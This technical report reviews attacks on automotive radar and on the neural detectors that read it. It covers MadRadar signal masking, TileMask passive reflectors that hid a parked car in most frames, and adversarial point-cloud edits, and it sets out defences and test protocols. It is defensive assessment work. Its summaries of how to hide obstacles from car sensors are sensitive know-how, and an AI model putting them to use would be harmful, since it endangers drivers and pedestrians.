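*MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that can hide objects even when the attacker starts without knowing the radar's settings. The system listens to about six frames (0.3 seconds at 20 frames per second) to estimate the settings and predict when the next frame will begin. It can then add a ghost, hide an object, or do both at once so that the object appears to move. The attacker must still know the position and speed of the object to be hidden.

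Most results for car-radar frequencies come from simulation. In 500 attacked frames, more than 90% of attempts to add a ghost succeeded, and 90% of the successful attempts placed the ghost within 1.28 m of the intended distance. The team's headline figure of 95% is how often the system estimates the settings well enough to attack, not how often an object disappears.

The simulation of the removal attack placed the attacker 75 m from the radar and used targets with an average radar cross-section of 15 dBsm, typical of a mid-sized car. Detection fell steeply for targets more than about 25 m away. At that distance, the car's echo is about as strong as the attacker's signal, and at shorter distances the echo is stronger. On a dry road, a car travelling at 52 km/h can stop within 25 m, not counting the time needed to confirm the detection.

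The same power balance gives rough figures for a pedestrian, whose echo is a hundred times weaker. It also shows why the threat model must state the attacker's position. The table assumes that the attacker's power stays the same.

| Attacker's position | Car detectable within | Pedestrian detectable within |
|---|---|---|
| 75 m from the radar throughout | 25 m | 8 m |
| Beside the obstacle | 8 m | 1 m |

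The hardware tests in the paper used a much simpler radar that the team had built, not a real car radar, as the title of Duke University's press release, *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*, could suggest. The prototype operated at 1.5 GHz because equipment for the car-radar band would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

In one trial, the attacker and the radar stood 15 m apart while a car drove away at about 9 m/s. The radar stopped detecting the car as soon as the attack began, when the car was 50 m away. In another, the attacking equipment was in the boot of a car driving away from the radar, and the radar measured that car as approaching. Hunt and colleagues give no success rate for removing objects from the radar's output on hardware, so these trials show that removal is possible but not how reliable it is.

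In hardware tests, 90% of MadRadar's ghost objects fell within 9.67 m of the intended distance, a wide margin on a road, although the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes its attacks as highly precise. The prototype could separate objects only if they were at least 6 m apart, so a whole car fitted into one range cell. On a radar with a resolution of 15 cm, a car covers 30 cells, and an attacker would probably have to hide most of them to hide the car.

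Yan and colleagues, and Ordean and Garcia, had already made objects disappear before MadRadar, which Hunt and colleagues call the first attack to do so. MadRadar's more convincing advance is that it hides a chosen object without the attacker knowing the radar's settings beforehand.

Later work has added control over direction. Xiao, Zhou and Yan, in *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 poster, simulated ghosts at chosen distances and angles, with average errors of 0.45 m and 2.67 degrees. At 100 m, that angular error shifts a ghost 4.7 m sideways, more than the width of a lane, so a ghost meant for the car's own lane could appear in the next one.

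### What this means for learned detectors

Most of these studies tested attacks on conventional processing, although TileMask, a study of reflective objects, uses a learned detector to compare its method with spoofing. How far the results apply to a neural network depends on the network's input. The removal results apply almost directly to networks that take the point cloud as input, because they cannot recover an echo that CFAR has discarded.

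A network that takes the radar tensor as input receives both the obstacle's echo and the signals meant to hide it. The network might learn to tell them apart, especially if they arrive from different directions. For example, a radar with a resolution of 1.8 degrees can separate an obstacle straight ahead in the lane from a transmitter 75 m ahead and 4 m to the side, which is 3 degrees off centre. But if the training data contained nothing similar, the network might give the whole area a low score. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a neural network could recognise their masking signals, but they did not build one, and they expect it would need a lot of computation.

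Jamming strong enough to overload the receiver impairs every kind of detector, because it distorts the signal before any software processes it.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests networks that combine camera and radar data. It adds points to the radar point cloud, deletes points or changes their distances, and raises the percentage of affected points in steps. Such tests can show how much a network depends on its radar points, but not whether a real transmitter could delete the same points, because the researchers edit the data directly.

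To test a particular system, an assessor can record a staged attack and run both CFAR and the network on the same raw samples, as in the test with unfamiliar objects. If neither detects the obstacle, engineers should check whether the receiver was overloaded before retraining the network.

### Defences and attackers who know about them

Many spoofing attacks depend on predicting the radar's next transmission, so one defence is to vary the chirps unpredictably. Hunt and colleagues randomised the start time of each frame and tested this against an attacker who expected it. The randomisation made it harder to place ghosts precisely, but the attacker detected it and switched to masking a much wider range of distances and speeds. The radar still lost the target.

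This test is useful because the attacker adapted, but it covered only frame timing on the 1.5 GHz prototype. Ordean and Garcia consider random changes to the starting frequency more promising. They say this would defeat their own attack if it worked in practice, but the evidence they cite comes from simulations. Miccoli and colleagues simulated frequency-changing strategies that look similar in 2026, but they studied accidental interference, not an attacker.

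Unpredictable chirps hinder mmSpoof less, because it sends back whatever signal it receives. Vennam and colleagues argue that it would therefore work against radars that use frequency hopping, although they did not test this. They concede that changing the slope with every chirp would make the false distances inaccurate, because the device could not estimate each new slope in time.

Another defence is for the radar to listen before transmitting, or to skip transmissions at random. Any radar-like signal it receives during the silence must come from another source. This can expose an attacker that relies on predicting the radar's transmissions, but not a device like mmSpoof, which falls silent when the radar does. An ordinary car radar nearby can also trigger an alarm, so the alarm alone does not prove an attack.

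The software can also check whether a detection moves in a physically possible way. At 20 frames per second, an object approaching at 20 m/s should come 1 m closer in each frame. The check can reject a ghost that jumps 10 m between frames, but Komissarov and Wool designed their ghosts to follow the laws of vehicle motion. Vennam and colleagues also adjusted the signal strength to match the false distance.

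A motion check can help against removal if the radar detected the obstacle before the attack began. A car 50 m ahead cannot vanish in a twentieth of a second, so the software can keep the track for a while and slow the vehicle. The check does not help when the attack hides the obstacle from the start, because no track exists. Keeping tracks for longer makes the vehicle more likely to brake for something that has left its path.

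| Defence | Attack it answers | Weakness | Test against an attacker who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frame timing | ghosts that rely on prediction | wider masking still hides the target | yes, on a 1.5 GHz prototype |
| Random starting frequency | transmitters that copy the chirp | mmSpoof may return the changed signal | none reported in these studies |
| Listening during a pause | transmitters that rely on prediction | mmSpoof pauses too | argued by Vennam and colleagues, not tested |
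| Motion check | ghosts that jump or have the wrong speed | ghosts can follow realistic paths | Komissarov and Wool made such ghosts, over cables |
| Monitoring the overall noise | jamming and wide masking | masking around one object barely raises the total | argued by Hunt and colleagues, not tested |

Random timing and noise monitoring might work better together. Random timing forced MadRadar to spread its signal widely, which should make the signal easier to detect by monitoring the noise. The experiment did not test this combination. Comparing radar with other sensors is another defence, but an attacker may target several sensors at once.

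Methods for repairing accidental interference are a poor substitute for these defences. Many detect interference by finding unusual bursts in the raw signal, but Hunt and colleagues report that MadRadar's masking signal resembles an ordinary echo at that stage.

### Attacks outside research

The attacks described here were all research demonstrations and are not evidence that anyone has attacked a car radar in traffic. Such attacks may still have happened, since these studies did not search for them. A real attack would be hard to recognise afterwards, because jamming can look like interference from other cars and a point cloud does not show why an obstacle is missing.

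To find out whether attacks occur, developers should therefore save raw radar samples whenever the noise rises suddenly or a confirmed obstacle disappears while still within the radar's view, including samples from just before the event.

### Running the test

Live tests should take place in a shielded chamber or on an isolated track, with the radio regulator's permission, because the signals could affect other cars. The targets should include a stopped car and a pedestrian dummy, because the strength of their echoes relative to the attacker's signal differs so much. For each target, testers should compare runs with the transmitter off, on from the start of the approach, and switched on after the tracker has confirmed the obstacle. The equipment should stay in place when it is off, because it also reflects radar.

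For each run, testers should record where the system confirmed the obstacle, whether it reported a problem, and what the car did next. A warning that the radar is unreliable helps only if the car can still slow down in time. The most dangerous result is a missed obstacle with no warning, so testers should count these misses separately from those that came with a warning.

The attack team should then receive a full description of the defences and try again. If the car misses no obstacles in 20 independent runs, its true miss rate under that attack could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Twenty identical runs also provide little evidence about other positions and timings, and a real attacker could keep trying different ones until one worked.

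## Testing against reflective objects and altered data

An attacker can also hide an obstacle without transmitting anything. A passive object fixed to a parked car changes the car's echo, and a neural network may then fail to recognise the car. Varying the chirps or checking for foreign signals does little against such an object, because it reflects only what the radar sends. Much research on fooling networks alters stored data instead, which is cheaper, but a real object might not be able to cause the same change.

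### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a network gives a wrong output. For a network f, an input x with the correct answer y, and a measure of error L, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. In a radar map, for instance, ε could be the largest change allowed in any one cell. An attacker who wants the network to miss an obstacle tries to push its confidence score below the detection threshold.

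Small changes to a radar map can be enough to mislead a network, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a network multiplies each of the 16,384 cells in a 128 by 128 map by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, then adds the results to get a score. Randomly raising or lowering each cell by 0.01 typically moves the score by about 0.001. Changing each cell by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.16, which is 128 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker with a copy of one can calculate how its error responds to each cell. Adding random noise to recordings is therefore a poor way to test robustness to adversarial examples.

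An attacker can alter a point cloud by moving, removing or adding points. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a method for finding harmful movements. The method repeatedly moves the points a short way in the direction that increases the error, then pulls back any point that has gone farther than ε.

### A digital attack on radar point clouds

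In *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers*, Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik (2025) tested an adversarial attack on their network R-PointNet, which classifies targets from radar points collected over a few frames. They adapted a method by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. On recorded radar measurements, the network performed much worse after changes that they call indistinguishable.

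The network classifies targets, so the attack changes an object's label but does not by itself remove the object. A wrong label can still cause a miss if it marks the obstacle as safe to drive over.

Limiting attacks to changes too small to see makes sense for photographs, where a person might notice the tampering. The reason for this limit is less clear for radar, because nobody watches a car's point cloud while the car is driving. An attacker on the road can therefore make large changes, as long as a real object can produce them.

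### Why real reflections may not produce the change

Unlike a digital attack, a real reflector cannot change individual cells of a radar map independently, because its echo adds a tone to every sample of the chirp, and the Fourier transforms spread that tone over several neighbouring cells in a fixed pattern. The attacker can still choose where to put reflectors and how strongly they reflect.

The change must also keep working as the radar approaches the object. For example, a parked car may have one reflecting point straight ahead of the radar and another 1 m to the side. As the radar moves from 20 m to 10 m away, the difference between their round-trip distances grows from 5 cm to 10 cm, an increase of about 13 wavelengths. Echoes that cancel in one frame may therefore reinforce each other in the next.

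A digital attack can also give every radar point a new speed, whereas an object fixed rigidly to a parked car is as stationary as the car. This matters because networks can rely heavily on speed. *Towards Pedestrian Detection in Radar Point Clouds with PointNets*, a study from the supplier Aptiv, altered radar points to see how four detection methods responded, and found that speed was the most important feature for detecting pedestrians. A digital attack that changes speeds may therefore look very effective but be impossible to reproduce with a fixed passive object. A transmitter such as mmSpoof can change the measured speed, so the result could still apply to an attacker who has one.

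Attacks on 3D shapes can lose much of their effect between the computer and the real world. *Hide in Thicket* (Lou, 2024) attributes this loss mainly to three kinds of change: isolated points away from the surface, movements of points that leave the shape unchanged, and rotations or similar transformations of the whole object. Its remedy is to resample and transform the points before each step of the search, so that only real changes of shape can contribute to the attack.

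A digital test can also understate the danger, because a passive object may change a few strong echoes by far more than the limit ε allows. A network that resists every change within ε may still miss a car carrying such an object.

### TileMask

In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) carried out the main physical experiment on a learned car-radar detector. They mounted a Texas Instruments radar on the front of a test car and processed its signal with RODNet, the network that reads range-angle maps. At each of four sites, the test car approached a parked saloon from 20 m to 2 m, ten times with two small passive objects on the saloon's rear and ten times without them.

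| Frames compared | Recall without the objects | Recall with the objects |
|---|---|---|
| First site | 93% | 9% |
| Second site | 94% | 6% |
| Third site | 98% | 9% |
| Fourth site | 93% | 4% |
| 14–20 m away, all sites | 89% | 0% |
| 8–14 m away, all sites | 95% | 0% |
| 2–8 m away, all sites | 97% | 20% |
| All frames | 95% of 2,243 | 7% of 2,316 |

Zhu and colleagues tested the objects at four sites they had not used when designing them. The surroundings included trees, buildings, traffic and pedestrians. Approaches with the objects averaged 58 frames, and the network detected the car in an average of four of them, always within 8 m.

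By the stopping-distance formula, a car travelling at 30 km/h with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s² needs

8.33 × 0.5 + 8.33²/12 = 10 m

A car relying on this detector alone would therefore have hit the parked car in all 40 approaches. Even if a single detection at 8 m triggered the brakes, the car could stop in time only from about 26 km/h or less. If the approaches were independent, these 40 failures would put the true encounter miss rate at 93% or more, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to this combination of radar, network, objects and car.

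The paper's 93% attack success rate is the share of frames in which the network missed the car, including those it would have missed without an attack, about 5% of the total. Excluding those frames makes little difference here, but it would matter for a detector that misses 30% of frames without any attack.

The same approach also hid a pedestrian. The network detected the pedestrian in 89% of 2,321 frames across 20 runs without the objects, but in only 5% of 2,024 frames across 20 runs with them. The pedestrian results are not broken down by distance, so they do not show whether the few detections came early enough for the vehicle to stop.

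### Other cars and other networks

An attacker may not have an exact model of the target car or a copy of the network. Zhu and colleagues tested the attack without an exact car model by putting the same objects on a different saloon. The network missed this car in 88% of 1,186 frames over 20 drives. In simulation, the objects hid two more saloons in 85% and 89% of frames but an SUV in only 38%, probably because the SUV's shape produces a different pattern of echoes. Objects designed for the SUV hid it in 93% of frames.

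They then tested three other networks. The table gives the share of frames in which each network missed the car. The last column comes from the defence that Zhu and colleagues tested in simulation, discussed below.

| Network | Objects designed for this network | Objects designed for RODNet | After retraining as a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RODNet | 93% | – | 34% |
| RODNet-hgwi | 87% | 65% | 30% |
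| RODCSN | 85% | 50% | 35% |
| SENet | 95% | 72% | 46% |

Keeping a network secret therefore gives some protection, but not enough to rely on. For the same reason, a test using objects from a published study will probably understate what an attacker with a copy of the network could do.

The effect on encounter misses depends on which frames the network misses. At 30 km/h and 20 frames per second, the radar records about 24 frames between 20 m and 10 m, enough for four groups of five. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the three-of-five rule would fail in all four groups in 6% of approaches with RODCSN, 34% with RODNet-hgwi and 55% with SENet.

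However, the detections in the main experiment all came at short range. If RODCSN also missed the car in the farther half of each approach and detected it in the nearer half, it would first detect the car at 11 m. That is barely enough distance to confirm the car and stop from 30 km/h, and too little from 35 km/h. The 50% figure is therefore consistent with both a detector that nearly always recovers in time and one that never does.

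### Why it works, and why spoofing did not

To explain the results, Zhu and colleagues calculated how strongly the echo from each small part of the car affected RODNet's output. The most important parts were in a few areas, mostly around the strongest reflections. Strong echoes make up most of the signal, so the network learns to rely on them during training, and when something changes those echoes, it no longer recognises the pattern of a car. The surroundings had little influence. In eight simulated scenes, they were only 2–7% as important as the target and its objects, which helps explain why the attack worked at all four sites.

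The attack can succeed without making the whole car invisible to radar, so it may not work on radars without neural networks. Constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection picks out cells with strong returns, whether or not they form the pattern of a car, so it might still have detected the target. Running CFAR on the same recordings would test this.

Simple flat reflective objects placed at random reduced recall only slightly, from 95% without an attack to 93%. This suggests that an ordinary sign on the back of a car will rarely hide the car by accident, although the experiment covered only a small range of objects.

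For comparison, Zhu and colleagues tested a spoofing method that adds a false object with a strong reflection near the real one. This method can fool simple processing that treats the strongest reflection in an area as the object. RODNet still detected the car in 85% of frames, because the false object did not change the pattern of the car's own echoes.

This comparison does not show that neural networks resist spoofing in general. The researchers tested only one spoofing method, and they added the false signal to the received data rather than transmitting it. A masking signal like MadRadar's raises the background around the target instead of adding a separate object, so it could affect a network very differently.

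### What TileMask leaves open

All approaches began at 20 m, which is less than the 23 m a car needs to stop from 50 km/h. Recall with the objects was lowest at the longer distances, so the attack might also work beyond 20 m. The data are not enough to be confident of this, because the angles and relative strengths of the echoes and the number of cells a car covers all change with distance.

RODNet and the other three networks are research detectors. A production system may use a radar with finer resolution, add height measurements, or run a conventional detector alongside the network. The test also used radar alone, without a tracker, a braking system or other sensors. Tracking might help if the car detected the obstacle before the attack took effect, but in this test the network already missed it in the 14–20 m band.

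These limits weaken the study as evidence about cars on the road. Its basic finding is still just as serious, because nobody could have told from the 95% recall in ordinary tests that a small change to the target could reduce recall to 7%.

### MetaWave and engineered surfaces

In *MetaWave*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) also used passive objects, but to falsify the radar's measurements of distance, angle and speed. They assume an attacker who knows the radar's frequency and bandwidth but not the algorithm that interprets the signal. They tested the attacks in 20 environments and reported success rates of 97% for distance, 96% for angle and 91% for speed. The introduction describes these rates as averages, but the abstract gives them as the best results.

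The figures concern false measurements, so they can't be compared with TileMask's share of missed frames. Zhu and colleagues also object that MetaWave's absorbing tags work only at frequencies well below the 77 GHz of car radar. But absorption is only one of MetaWave's methods, and Chen and colleagues say most of their materials cover a wide range of frequencies. A later paper, *mmVanish*, extends the vanishing attack to several radars, so a second radar on the same car may not be an independent check.

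Recent work uses metasurfaces, panels of many small elements that control how radio waves reflect. Some panels can switch their elements electronically during operation. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues used such a panel to imitate human activity in indoor Wi-Fi sensing (*Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, 2026). When the attacker estimated the signal with a separate antenna, a classifier trained only on genuine recordings assigned 58% of the imitations to the intended activity, compared with 20% by chance.

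The method of Kortz and colleagues tries to reproduce the measurement that a different scene would give. If the copy is good enough, even a perfect network will accept it, so retraining cannot solve the problem. They distinguish this method from an adversarial example, which leaves the measurement close to that of the real scene and exploits a weakness in the network.

The experiment has limited relevance to car radar. The room was static, the transmitter and receiver were separate, and the attacker could add a false event but could not remove the fixed reflections already there. A convincing copy also became harder to produce as the number of signal values to match increased. A moving radar with many antennas may therefore be a much harder target, but Kortz and colleagues did not test one.

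| Method | What it changes | Where researchers tested it | Could retraining the network help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TileMask | pattern of strong and weak echoes | car radar approaching a parked car | yes, partly |
| MetaWave | measured distance, angle and speed | millimetre-wave radar in 20 environments | only if the false measurement differs from a real one |
| Switchable panel, by Kortz and colleagues | the whole measured signal | indoor Wi-Fi | not against a perfect copy |

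Passive attacks are also hard to recognise. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* that there may be no transmitter to locate, so a detector has to distinguish the attack from blockage, movement, fading or a hardware fault. They also say that few incidents outside research have been publicly documented.

The same physics can make a car easier to detect. *Optically Transparent Meta-Grating Embedded in Rear Windshields for Automotive Radar Detection* (2026) describes a transparent structure in the rear window that strengthens the echo. Tests with a Texas Instruments radar showed a stronger signal and stable speed tracking. Extrapolated to a full window, the results give a radar cross-section of up to 1,000 m² and a detection range beyond 500 m. The fourth-power law gives a similar range, since a hundredfold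 increase in cross-section from 10 m² extends the range 3.2 times, from 175 m to about 550 m.

A stronger echo would help a conventional detector, but its effect on a neural network needs testing. The network might rely even more on one small area, which an attacker could then target. The echo could also spill into more neighbouring cells and mask a pedestrian standing near the car.

### Retraining as a defence

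The usual defence is adversarial training, which includes attacks in the training process. For a network with weights θ, it solves

minimise over θ: average of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

In adversarial training, the inner step finds the permitted change to each training example that most increases the network's error, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The network learns to resist only the kinds of changes permitted in the inner step. If these are small edits to individual cells, training may do little to protect against a passive object that alters several strong echoes at once.

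Zhu and colleagues based a related method on their explanation of the weakness. They randomly varied the strength of the echoes from the most important parts of a simulated car, and penalised the network for relying much more on those parts than on the rest. In digital tests, this reduced the attack's success against RODNet from 92% to 34% on average. The paper's text gives a range of 30–40% for the networks, but its results include 46% for SENet.

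The reduction is large, but 34% of frames missed is still about seven times the 5% missed without an attack in the road tests. If the missed frames are the most distant third of each approach, the first detection comes at about 14 m, too late to stop from 40 km/h. Zhu and colleagues don't report how the retrained networks perform without an attack or make clear whether they redesigned the objects for those networks. If they didn't, an attacker who adapts to the defence could cause considerably more missed frames.

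Another defence would be to run CFAR alongside the network and slow the car when a strong stationary echo persists in its lane but the network does not label it. This might detect another car that TileMask hides from the network, though the TileMask experiments did not test this defence. It would also bring back the false alarms from metal plates and overhead signs that designers use the network to avoid.

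### What a guarantee would require

A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against a better one. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) distinguishes this kind of empirical evidence from a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. It calls randomized smoothing the strongest certification method.

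Randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight guarantee for this method. With two possible answers, the result cannot change as long as the total change to the input is smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the cells.

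The earlier CFAR example shows why this is difficult for radar. The parked car's cell had a power of 380 and the pedestrian's cell 12, with average noise of 1. As amplitudes (the square roots of power), these are 19.5, 3.5 and 1. A guarantee that covers the loss of the car's whole echo needs R to be at least 19.5. If 99.9% of noisy copies give the right answer, Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.09, so σ must be about 6.3. The added noise would then be nearly twice as large as the pedestrian's echo, which could make the network miss the pedestrian.

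The calculation also takes too long to run while driving. Showing with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of noisy copies give the right answer requires about 6,900 copies without an error. At 20 frames per second, the network would have to run about 138,000 times a second. Developers could still use the method offline to compare two networks on a sample of recordings.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists several smoothing methods for point clouds, including PointGuard. It notes that smoothing shrinks the network's decision regions, which it calls an open problem. Nobody appears to have published a robustness guarantee of this kind for a car-radar detector. If a supplier offers one, an assessor should ask what changes it covers, because a guarantee against small edits to stored points is little evidence of robustness to objects placed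 on a car.

### A test protocol

Testing can start with recordings because each attempt takes little effort. Engineers should first alter position, speed and echo strength separately to find which the network depends on most. They should then simulate changes to the echoes from parts of the target and pass the resulting raw samples through the complete processing chain. Editing the final map or point cloud helps find weaknesses, but the test report should state that nobody has shown a real object could cause those changes.

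Testers should repeat the strongest attacks from the simulation on a closed track, with a stopped car and a pedestrian dummy as targets. Each approach must begin beyond the stopping distance plus the distance needed for confirmation. With five frames for confirmation, this is about 27 m at 50 km/h and 58 m at 80 km/h. Testers should run the following series for each target, varying the order so that changes in weather or sensor temperature do not favour one series.

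| Objects on the target | What the runs measure |
|---|---|
| None | normal recall and encounter misses |
| Ordinary objects of similar size in the same places | the effect of covering part of the target |
| Objects designed for a different network | the risk from an attacker without a copy of the network |
| Objects designed for the network before the defence | protection against a known attack |
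| Objects designed for the defended system | protection against an attacker who adapts |

For the last series, the attack team needs the retrained network, the radar settings, the confirmation rule and a description of every defence. The report should state how long the team worked and how many designs it tried, since an attack that fails after two days is weaker evidence of robustness than one that fails after two months. Some runs should also use different chirp settings, because a passive object that works with one setting may fail with another.

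If a team tests several designs and picks the one that caused the most misses, it needs to measure that design's miss rate again in new runs, because chance may have inflated the first result. Suppose ten designs each cause a miss in 10% of approaches. If the team tries each one 20 times, there is a 76% chance that at least one will cause four or more misses and so appear to work at least 20% of the time.

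Testers should report encounter misses and recall by distance for each series, and run CFAR on the same raw samples, as in the earlier tests. If CFAR also misses the target, the object has probably weakened the echo itself, and retraining is unlikely to be enough. The published report can give these results without describing the objects in enough detail for someone to copy them.

Engineers must also repeat the false-braking tests after any retraining, because a network can appear more robust just by reporting more objects, even on an empty road.

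## Checking whether cameras and lidar make up for a radar miss

A car whose radar misses a pedestrian can still stop in time if a camera or lidar detects the pedestrian and the software acts on that detection. Before counting on this, an assessor has to check how often the other sensors detect what the radar misses, and whether the car brakes in response.

### When one sensor detects the obstacle and another does not

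Sensor fusion combines radar with cameras or lidar to produce one set of detections. Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian beside a parked car, but CFAR discards the pedestrian's radar echo. The fused result then depends on where in the processing the software combines the sensors.

| Type of fusion | How it works | Result for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Early | one network receives the raw or lightly processed data of both sensors | depends on what the network learned |
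| Middle | separate networks extract features from each sensor, and another combines them | depends on what the network learned |
| Late | each sensor has its own detector, and a rule merges the results | depends on the rule |
| Cascaded | one sensor selects regions, and the others examine only those | detected if the camera selects the regions, probably lost if the radar does |

In early and middle fusion, engineers cannot tell from the code whether cameras and lidar will make up for a radar miss. If the training data rarely contained pedestrians without a radar echo, the network may have learned to associate a missing echo with a clear lane.

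In late fusion, designers must choose how to combine the sensors' separate detections. Suppose radar and a second sensor each miss 1% of obstacles and report a false obstacle on 0.1% of empty stretches of road, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses only 0.01% of obstacles, but brakes for nothing on about 0.2% of empty stretches. If both sensors must agree, the car brakes for nothing on one empty stretch in a million, but misses about 2% of obstacles, twice as many as with radar alone. Emergency braking in Ford's Mach-E was close to this second rule, because it required the highest confidence from the combined camera and radar data.

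In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) estimated how much several published systems depend on each sensor. They disturbed one sensor at a time and measured how much the confidence of the final detection changed. The table gives each sensor's share of the total effect.

| System | Type | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
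| WBFusion | late | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| RadarNet | middle | 90% | – | 10% |
| CRFNet | middle | – | 77% | 23% |
| LFusion | middle | – | 31% | 69% |
| HD-FPNet | cascaded | 19% | 72% | 9% |
| RRPN | cascaded | – | 1% | 99% |

RRPN uses radar to select regions, so its camera can hardly make up for a radar miss. In HD-FPNet and CRFNet, the radar can hardly make up for a camera miss. These shares come from one kind of disturbance and might differ for another, but they show that the number of sensors on a car is a poor guide to how many backups it has.

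### The redundancy arithmetic

If a radar and a camera each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle 1 time in a million. To allow for shared causes, engineers can assume that a fraction β of each sensor's misses comes from something that defeats both. For a miss rate of p per sensor, the chance that both miss is then

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 5%, the first term is 1 in 20,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million, so shared causes account for nearly all joint misses.

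| Share of misses with a common cause | Both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 1,700 |

Improving each sensor separately does little when most joint misses have a shared cause. In the 5% case, halving the rate of misses that are not shared lowers the joint miss rate only from 1 in 19,600 to 1 in 19,900. Adding a third sensor doesn't help either if the same cause makes it miss too.

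The size of β for real car sensors is uncertain, but experiments with image networks give reason for caution. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of networks to classify small pictures. The correlation between the two networks' errors was close to 0.60 even when they had different training data, designs and starting weights. At low miss rates, a correlation of that size has about the same effect as the 60% in the table.

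Giving the networks different views of a 3D shape, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation between their errors but did not make the errors independent. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but made the individual networks perform worse. Radar and cameras differ far more than two views of a handwritten digit, so the correlation between their errors may be much lower, but assuming that it is zero would be unjustified.

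Assuming that the sensors miss obstacles independently greatly reduces the testing a developer needs. Showing with 95% confidence that a whole system misses fewer than 1 obstacle in a million takes about 3 million approaches without a miss. If the sensors are independent, the developer only has to show that each misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 approaches per sensor. But those approaches cannot establish independence, since even showing that joint misses are rarer than 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000 approaches with both sensors recording and no joint miss.

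### What makes sensors miss together

Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion software often assumes sensors degrade independently. That assumption is reasonable when low sun blinds a camera and leaves the radar unaffected, but several other causes can degrade two or more sensors at once.

| Shared cause | Example | Sensors affected |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | dense fog | camera and lidar |
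| Dirt | slush thrown up by a lorry | any sensors in its path |
| Blocked view | a child behind a parked van | all sensors at the front |
| Unusual object | a fallen motorcyclist | every network that lacked such examples in training |
| Training labels | people labelling the data overlooked distant pedestrians | every network trained on those labels |
| Common computer | an overloaded processor delivers old frames | all |
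| Calibration | the stored angle between radar and camera is wrong | the match between them |

Networks that share no hardware can still make the same errors if they were trained on the same labels. RODNet, a radar network, learned largely from camera labels, including their errors. The camera network in CRN, a well-known camera-radar detector, was trained on lidar measurements to estimate distance.

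A calibration fault can make late fusion fail even when both sensors detect the obstacle. If the radar is misaligned by 1 degree, its detection of a pedestrian 100 m away is 1.7 m to one side of the camera's. The two boxes do not overlap, so the software may record two objects, each detected by only one sensor. If braking requires both sensors to agree, the car does not brake for either object. Possenti and colleagues add that changing the weight given to each sensor cannot correct this offset, and that each sensor appears to work correctly when checked alone.

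Weather is the clearest reason to keep radar alongside the optical sensors. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues, 2026), simulated fog and rain degraded both the cameras and the lidar at once, and replacing the degraded lidar with radar substantially improved detection. But the simulation left the radar data unchanged because no validated model of radar in bad weather was available, so it could not show a radar miss caused by weather. In clear weather, the radar-camera system scored 75.6 out of 100, compared with 83.7 for the lidar-camera system.

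### Corrupting the camera or the radar

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, from October 2026, tested five fusion networks on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. Two, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate distances. The researchers applied eight disturbances to the camera images, such as blur and lens distortion, and three to the radar points. These are the two detectors' mAP scores under the strongest version of several disturbances.

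| Disturbance | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tests: none | 0.380 | 0.575 |
| 70% of radar points deleted | 0.370 | 0.559 |
| False points added, equal to 50% of the originals | 0.372 | 0.537 |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 0.365 | 0.530 |
| Camera tests: none | 0.363 | 0.473 |
| Lens distortion | 0.270 | 0.366 |
| Horizontal blur | 0.271 | 0.353 |

Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's score by 3%, and blurring the camera images horizontally lowered it by 25%. The baseline score was 0.575 in the radar test and 0.473 in the camera test, so only the changes within each test are comparable. The radar baseline matches the score that *CRN* (2023), the detector's original paper, reports for its largest version. The researchers may therefore have used a smaller version in the camera tests, which could respond differently.

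The camera result is probably worse for an obstacle ahead than 25% suggests. The researchers altered only the front camera, but the score covers all six of the dataset's cameras, which face in all directions. Under five kinds of strong blur, CRN's score levelled off at about 0.353. One explanation is that the blur had removed almost everything the front camera contributed and that the other five cameras supplied most of the remaining score. If so, the intact radar did little to replace the front camera. A score for objects in the car's own lane would show whether this is right.

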